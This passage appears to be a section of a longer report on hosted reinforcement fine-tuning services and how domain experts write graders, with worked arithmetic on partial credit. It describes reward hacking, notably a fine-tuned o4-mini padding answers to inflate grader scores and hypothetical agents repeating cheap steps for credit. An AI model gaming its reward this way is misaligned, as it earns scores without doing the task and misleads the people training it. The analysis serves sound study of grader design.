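With hosted reinforcement fine-tuning, a dietitian or lawyer can have a model trained on their criteria without owning a data centre or writing a learning algorithm. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, and a provider such as Microsoft or Amazon uses them to train its own model. OpenAI introduced the technique in a research programme in December 2024 and later opened it to verified organisations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*. OpenAI is now closing its service, but other providers still offer the technique.

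### How the work divides

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the usual arrangement, in which the customer uploads one file of prompts for training and another for testing, along with any reference answers the grader needs. For each prompt, the service samples several answers, scores them with the grader and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The job ends when the data runs out or the customer stops it. *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes nearly the same loop.

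The provider chooses the learning algorithm, the models that customers can train and usually the models that can act as judges. It also limits what a grader can do. At OpenAI and Microsoft, grading code can't use the network and must finish within two minutes, so a lawyer couldn't use it to check each citation against a live database. Amazon runs the customer's code in a separate service and allows outside calls, though it advises keeping them to a minimum.

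A domain expert who can't program can still write instructions for a judging model in ordinary prose, but the set-up around them is technical. Microsoft (2026) warns that if a grader refers to a data field by the wrong name, the job may fail silently or score answers incorrectly. At OpenAI, an answer scores 0 if the grading code crashes. An expert who sees a row of zeros might rewrite good criteria when the fault is a misspelt field name. Microsoft's portal can draft a grader from a written description, but the first few attempts may be invalid, according to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)*.

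### Which services are open

OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, only organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have been able to create training jobs, and they will lose that ability on 6 January 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning seems to have ended earlier, because it supported only o4-mini. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled that model and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

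Graders that customers used only to evaluate models were due to shut down with OpenAI's evaluation platform on 30 November, while those used in training follow the fine-tuning dates. OpenAI also set shutdown dates for all nine models it allowed as judges in graders: 23 October for four, 11 December for o3, and 14 January 2027 for the other four.

| Service | Models for reinforcement fine-tuning | Access |
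|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o4-mini | Closed to new customers; model due to shut down in October 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | o4-mini | Existing customers, until at least 16 April 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5 | By invitation; base model retires on 6 February 2027 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 32B | Open |

The Microsoft rows follow the company's June 2026 schedule. Microsoft planned to retire the base version of o4-mini on 16 October, after which only existing customers could train it. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists GPT-5 as generally available but restricts it to invited customers. After that date, Amazon is therefore the only one of these three open to new customers without an invitation.

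Two of Amazon's three models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B, are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. A customer who trains either one could rerun the same training on other hardware if Amazon closed its service. Customers who trained o4-mini can't do that and have to move to a different model.

### Who wrote the graders in published cases

The providers address their services mainly to programmers. Amazon's *AWS simplifies model customization to help customers build faster, more efficient AI* (2025) promises to put the technique "into the hands of any developer". OpenAI wrote its worked example for developers and machine-learning practitioners who already know its API and understand the basics of reinforcement fine-tuning. So a domain expert writing a grader alone is probably not the usual customer.

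OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* covers eight tasks from early users. Three involve code or scheduling: connecting components that test chip designs, writing short programs, and resolving calendar conflicts. The other five depend on professional judgement: assigning medical diagnosis codes, finding passages that support a legal claim, analysing tax questions, enforcing content policies, and reviewing legal documents. For tasks that extract facts, OpenAI wants domain experts to agree on the labelling scheme, but an engineer could easily be the one who turns that agreement into a grader. If so, the engineer decides how much credit a nearly right answer gets, even though the experts decide which answers are right.

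The gains that providers report can't show whether this division works. AWS advertises accuracy improvements of "up to 66% on average", and Techzine's *Microsoft expands fine-tuning capabilities in Azure AI Foundry* repeats a figure of 40% from early testers of OpenAI's service. An average over many customers doesn't show who wrote each grader or what it rewarded. Providers also choose which results to publish, and they have little reason to advertise a customer whose grader failed.

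OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) is a more useful worked example because it includes two failures. The company's own staff trained o4-mini to read a short medical case and name the most likely outcome in one phrase. They used 100 questions for training and 100 for testing, and wrote three graders in turn.

The initial grader compared the spelling of the answer with that of the reference. It gave "gallstone ileus" only 0.82 because the reference had a space in "gall stone". It gave 0.48 to "hypopituitarism" when the right answer was "pituitary adenoma", a different condition with some of the same letters. The reward stayed flat during training.

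Their second grader was a judging model with a points system:

| Feature of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Exactly the same words as the reference | 0.15 |
| A clinical synonym | 0.35 |
| The same family of diseases | 0.35 |
| Some words in common | 0.15 |
| Completely unrelated | −0.10 |

Before training, the staff asked another model, o3, whether the grader gave better answers higher scores, and revised the grader until its scores agreed with o3's judgment. They note that in real use domain experts should do this check. During training, scores sometimes rose by 20 to 30 percentage points because the model had begun to pad its answers. When the reference answer was "aspirin", it added a dose and a second drug. The prompt had asked for exactly one phrase, but the grader didn't penalize extra text, so a padded answer could still get the points for a synonym, a family and shared words, or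 0.85 in total. The check with o3 used answers from the untrained model, so it could easily miss behavior that appeared only during training.

The third grader put 90% of the weight on clinical meaning and 10% on spelling, with stricter limits on the output. OpenAI describes the result as sensitive to the domain, but a clinician might disagree. The rubric gives 0.85 for clinical meaning when only a "benign modifier" differs, and one of its examples of a benign modifier is "left". Suppose the reference is "right nephrectomy", the removal of the right kidney, and the model answers "left nephrectomy". If the judge follows that example, the score is

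(0.90 × 0.85) + (0.10 × 0.76) − 0.05 = 0.79

where 0.76 is the similarity in spelling and 0.05 is an optional penalty for a missing critical word. That is above the grader's own pass mark of 0.75, for removing the wrong kidney. A surgeon would probably have caught this on a first reading.

Across three tests of each model on the 100 held-out questions, the average score rose from 0.67 before training to 0.72 after. The third grader produced both these scores and the training rewards, so the tests can't reveal errors that the grader fails to detect. The gain is also small for 100 questions. If a question's score typically changed by 0.3 in either direction, the margin of error would be about 0.06, slightly more than the gain of 0.05.

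In the Vanguard case described earlier, the experts had a clearer role: they judged examples, and someone else turned their explanations into a rubric.

### A correct ranking with the wrong gaps

Many graders give partial credit, and here a domain expert can rank every answer correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a tax adviser gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.4 for a vague but harmless one ("this may depend on your circumstances") and 0 for a wrong one. Most advisers would agree with that order. If the model is right 30% of the time when it commits to an answer, committing earns

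(0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 0) = 0.3

on average, and vagueness earns 0.4 every time. Training therefore favours vagueness.

The calculation is the same as for the parked car and the crash, with the vague answer in place of staying parked. In general, if a vague answer scores v and a wrong one w, committing pays only when the chance p of being right satisfies

p > (v − w) / (1 − w)

When a wrong answer scores 0, the right-hand side is just v, so the score for a vague answer equals the confidence the model needs before committing is worthwhile. An adviser who gives a vague answer 0.4, thinking of it as "less than half marks", has made committing worthwhile only when the model is at least 40% confident.

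That might be what the adviser wants, and in medicine or tax many people would ask for much more than 40%. To require 90%, the adviser would have to give a vague answer 0.9, which few people would think of doing because it looks like praise for saying nothing. (Lowering the score for a wrong answer to −5 would also work, but OpenAI's graders generally return scores between 0 and 1.)

A model that can tell easy questions from hard ones will be vague only on the hard ones. Suppose it is right on 90% of 20 easy questions and 15% of 80 hard ones, or 30% overall.

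| Behaviour | Average score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always commits | 0.30 | 30% |
| Always vague | 0.40 | 0% |
| Commits only on the 20 easy questions | 0.50 | 18% |

The training score rises from 0.30 to 0.50 while the share of correct answers falls from 30% to 18%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful the wrong answers were. The model could also stop improving on the hard questions, because if it no longer attempts them, it never produces a correct answer for training to reinforce.

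OpenAI recommends checking that a judging model ranks answers in the same order as human experts do. The tax adviser's grader would pass this test because it ranks answers correctly. A better test would include gambles. The adviser could decide whether a model that is right three times in ten and wrong the other seven is better or worse than one that is always vague, and then check whether the grader's average scores agree. The risky policy in Muslimani and colleagues' driving example is such a gamble.

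Partial credit can also reward overconfidence. OpenAI's main guide has a sample grader for questions about a fictional company's security policy. The policy covers encryption of stored data but doesn't mention data in transit. For a question about data in transit, the judge's instructions score four explanations as follows.

| Explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Stored data is encrypted; someone needs to check data in transit | 1.0 |
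| Data is encrypted in transit and in storage | 0.5 |
| All data is protected with encryption | 0.25 |
| Data is not encrypted in transit | 0 |

The policy supports neither the second answer (yes) nor the fourth (no), but the second earns half marks and the fourth earns nothing, so a model that has to guess scores higher by guessing yes. The same instructions give 0 for inventing details of the policy, which the second answer arguably does. A separate check of whether the model answered "yes", "no" or "needs review" makes up the other half of the total score, so a false yes would get 0.25 overall. That is a low mark, but a security officer might consider a false assurance to a client the worst of the four answers.

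### Mistakes that return when the system acts in steps

Giving a finished answer a single score largely prevents the mistake that caused most of the invalid rewards in the grid study. The mistake returns when the grader gives credit for the individual steps of an agent that takes many of them, such as looking up records and sending messages.

Microsoft gives the example of an agent that should check whether a colleague is available before escalating a problem to them. It also advises customers to require critical intermediate steps and to give partial credit for several aspects of a run. Suppose a customer follows this advice by giving 0.5 for a correct escalation and 0.1 for every availability check, up to a total of 1. An agent that checks ten times and never escalates gets 1, while an agent that checks once and escalates correctly gets only 0.6. Giving the 0.1 only for the first check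 would remove the problem, just as the simulated arm could earn each target's bonus only once.

Even without repetition, adding up criteria causes the same problem as in the driving rewards. If outcome, tool use and safety each count for a third, an agent that fails only on safety still gets 0.67. OpenAI's and Microsoft's combined graders also allow multiplication and minimums. Multiplying the three scores would give the unsafe agent 0, and multiplying the name and email scores in OpenAI's earlier example would give 0 to any answer with a wrong address. The drawback is a sparser reward, because a model that fails one criterion every time gets no credit for improving on the others.

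### Missing conditions and unfamiliar models

The problem of missed side conditions applies fully to hosted training. OpenAI's staff wanted a single phrase and said so in the prompt, but still left that requirement out of the grader.

The prompts can have gaps too. OpenAI suggests starting with between several dozen and a few hundred examples, and AWS with 100 to 200. If, for example, one request in 100 comes from a pregnant patient asking about a diet, a random sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of including no such request. The expert's criterion for pregnancy would then have no effect on training. A domain expert can fix this by adding such prompts, and is more likely than an engineer to know which ones matter.

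The providers' charts may not reveal an omission. Microsoft advises customers that a large gap between the average rewards on training and validation prompts may mean the model is exploiting the grader. But the same grader produces both averages, so if padding raises the score on every medical question, both curves rise together. They may separate only when the model has learned something peculiar to the training prompts. Reading the answers during training, as Microsoft later advises, and comparing the grader's scores with human experts' ratings, as OpenAI advises, are better safeguards against the misleading curves seen in rubric training.

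A grader may also become fitted to one model, as rewards in the grid study became fitted to one algorithm. This is an inference from a similar process, since the evidence for reward overfitting comes from small networks in a grid, not from language models. OpenAI's staff revised their grader using answers from o4-mini and from the version of o4-mini that had learned to pad. The revised grader blocks padding, but a different model might exploit the rule about benign modifiers. If a customer raised the score for vague answers because o4-mini guessed too much, the same grader might make a more accurate model needlessly cautious.

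The current closures would expose such fitting. Customers who move from o4-mini to another model must train again, often with a new judge, because the old judges are being retired. Scores can change even if the rubric doesn't, because the new judge may interpret "mostly correct" more strictly. A customer could check this before training by having both judges score the same few hundred stored answers, but would have to train the new model to find out whether the grader suits it.

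Microsoft recommends validating a grader with o4-mini before using larger models. This saves money and catches faults in the setup, but it is weak evidence that the grader is safe for a larger model, which may exploit faults that o4-mini did not, as in Pan and colleagues' experiments. Microsoft also suggests starting with its cheapest judge and upgrading once the rubric is stable, which changes the reward function after the customer has finished testing it.

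### Whether domain experts would do worse

If more than half of a group of specialists wrote an invalid reward for a toy problem, dietitians and lawyers seem likely to do worse. They have had less practice, their tasks are harder to describe, and they can't inspect the code when something goes wrong. They may also not know that training will search for whatever the grader overlooks, which most specialists have at least heard of.

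One reply is that grading a finished answer is easier because there are no rewards to balance over time. OpenAI also restricts the method to tasks on which qualified experts, working independently, reach the same answer, so a grader can be close to an answer key. This reply is convincing for assigning diagnosis codes, but less so for open-ended work. AWS also recommends its service for creative writing, with a judging model as the grader, while Microsoft advises against using the method for style or tone. Partial credit also brings back some of the arithmetic, as the tax adviser's 0.4 shows.

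Subject knowledge is a second reason to expect better results. The wrong-kidney score is a medical mistake, and training in reinforcement learning would not help anyone notice it. Experts are also more likely to see that an answer has got worse even though its score has risen. But their knowledge helps only if they write it into the grader. The mathematics teachers mentioned earlier surely knew that a wrong step ruins an explanation, yet they wrote far fewer criteria about accuracy than language models did.

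Finally, newcomers may lack the specialists' habit of adding intermediate rewards, but they will probably learn it from the providers' guides, which recommend gradual scores and partial credit. This advice makes sense when success is rare, but OpenAI also requires that the model already succeed sometimes. Suppose the service samples eight answers to each prompt and the model succeeds on 20% of attempts at every prompt. Then 83% of prompts will produce at least one success and one failure, which is enough for the model to learn from a pass-or-fail grader. At a success rate of 1%, only 8% of prompts will produce both. Real prompts vary in difficulty, so the 83% figure would be somewhat lower in practice. A domain expert whose model already gets a fifth of its answers right could therefore start with a pass-or-fail grader and avoid having to choose a score for vague answers.

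The replies are weakest when the model being trained is an agent. An expert who grades a 30-step run faces the same problem as a specialist but lacks the specialist's training. The expert would be wise to work with an engineer who adds up the rewards for a few bad runs by hand.

### An experiment that could settle it

Gunjal and colleagues' comparison of physicians' rubrics with model-written ones comes closest to a direct test. But the physicians didn't revise their rubrics after seeing a trained model, and the study didn't compare them with a group of engineers or specialists.

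A better experiment would have domain experts, reinforcement learning specialists, and pairs with one of each write graders for the same task, with the same prompts, time and tools. The researchers would then train a model with each grader and compare its answers with the untrained model's.

A panel of domain experts who had not written the graders would compare whole answers without knowing which grader had been used in training. The panel would not score the answers with those graders or a shared rubric, because rubric scores can fail to show what the rubric omits. The panel would also check the answers against a list of side conditions that the researchers had fixed beforehand. The list would draw partly on real complaints, so that it included conditions experts tend to take for granted. A grader would count as valid if the panel preferred the trained model's answers and the model broke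 no more of these conditions than before training.

If 50% of one group's graders were valid and 80% of another's, the study would need about 39 authors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or 117 graders across the three groups. Training two base models with each grader would show whether some graders suited only one of the models, but would take 234 training runs. If every run reached the $5,000 at which Microsoft automatically pauses training, the total would be about $1.2 million, though training small open-weight models should cost far less.

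Half the authors in each group could also start by reading a one-page explanation of how a model in training can learn to exploit whatever a grader omits, and how the score for a vague answer determines how confident the model must be to give a specific one. If that page closed most of the gap between domain experts and specialists, providers could add it to their services at almost no cost. The researchers should repeat the experiment with an agent that works in steps, where the specialists' training ought to matter most.
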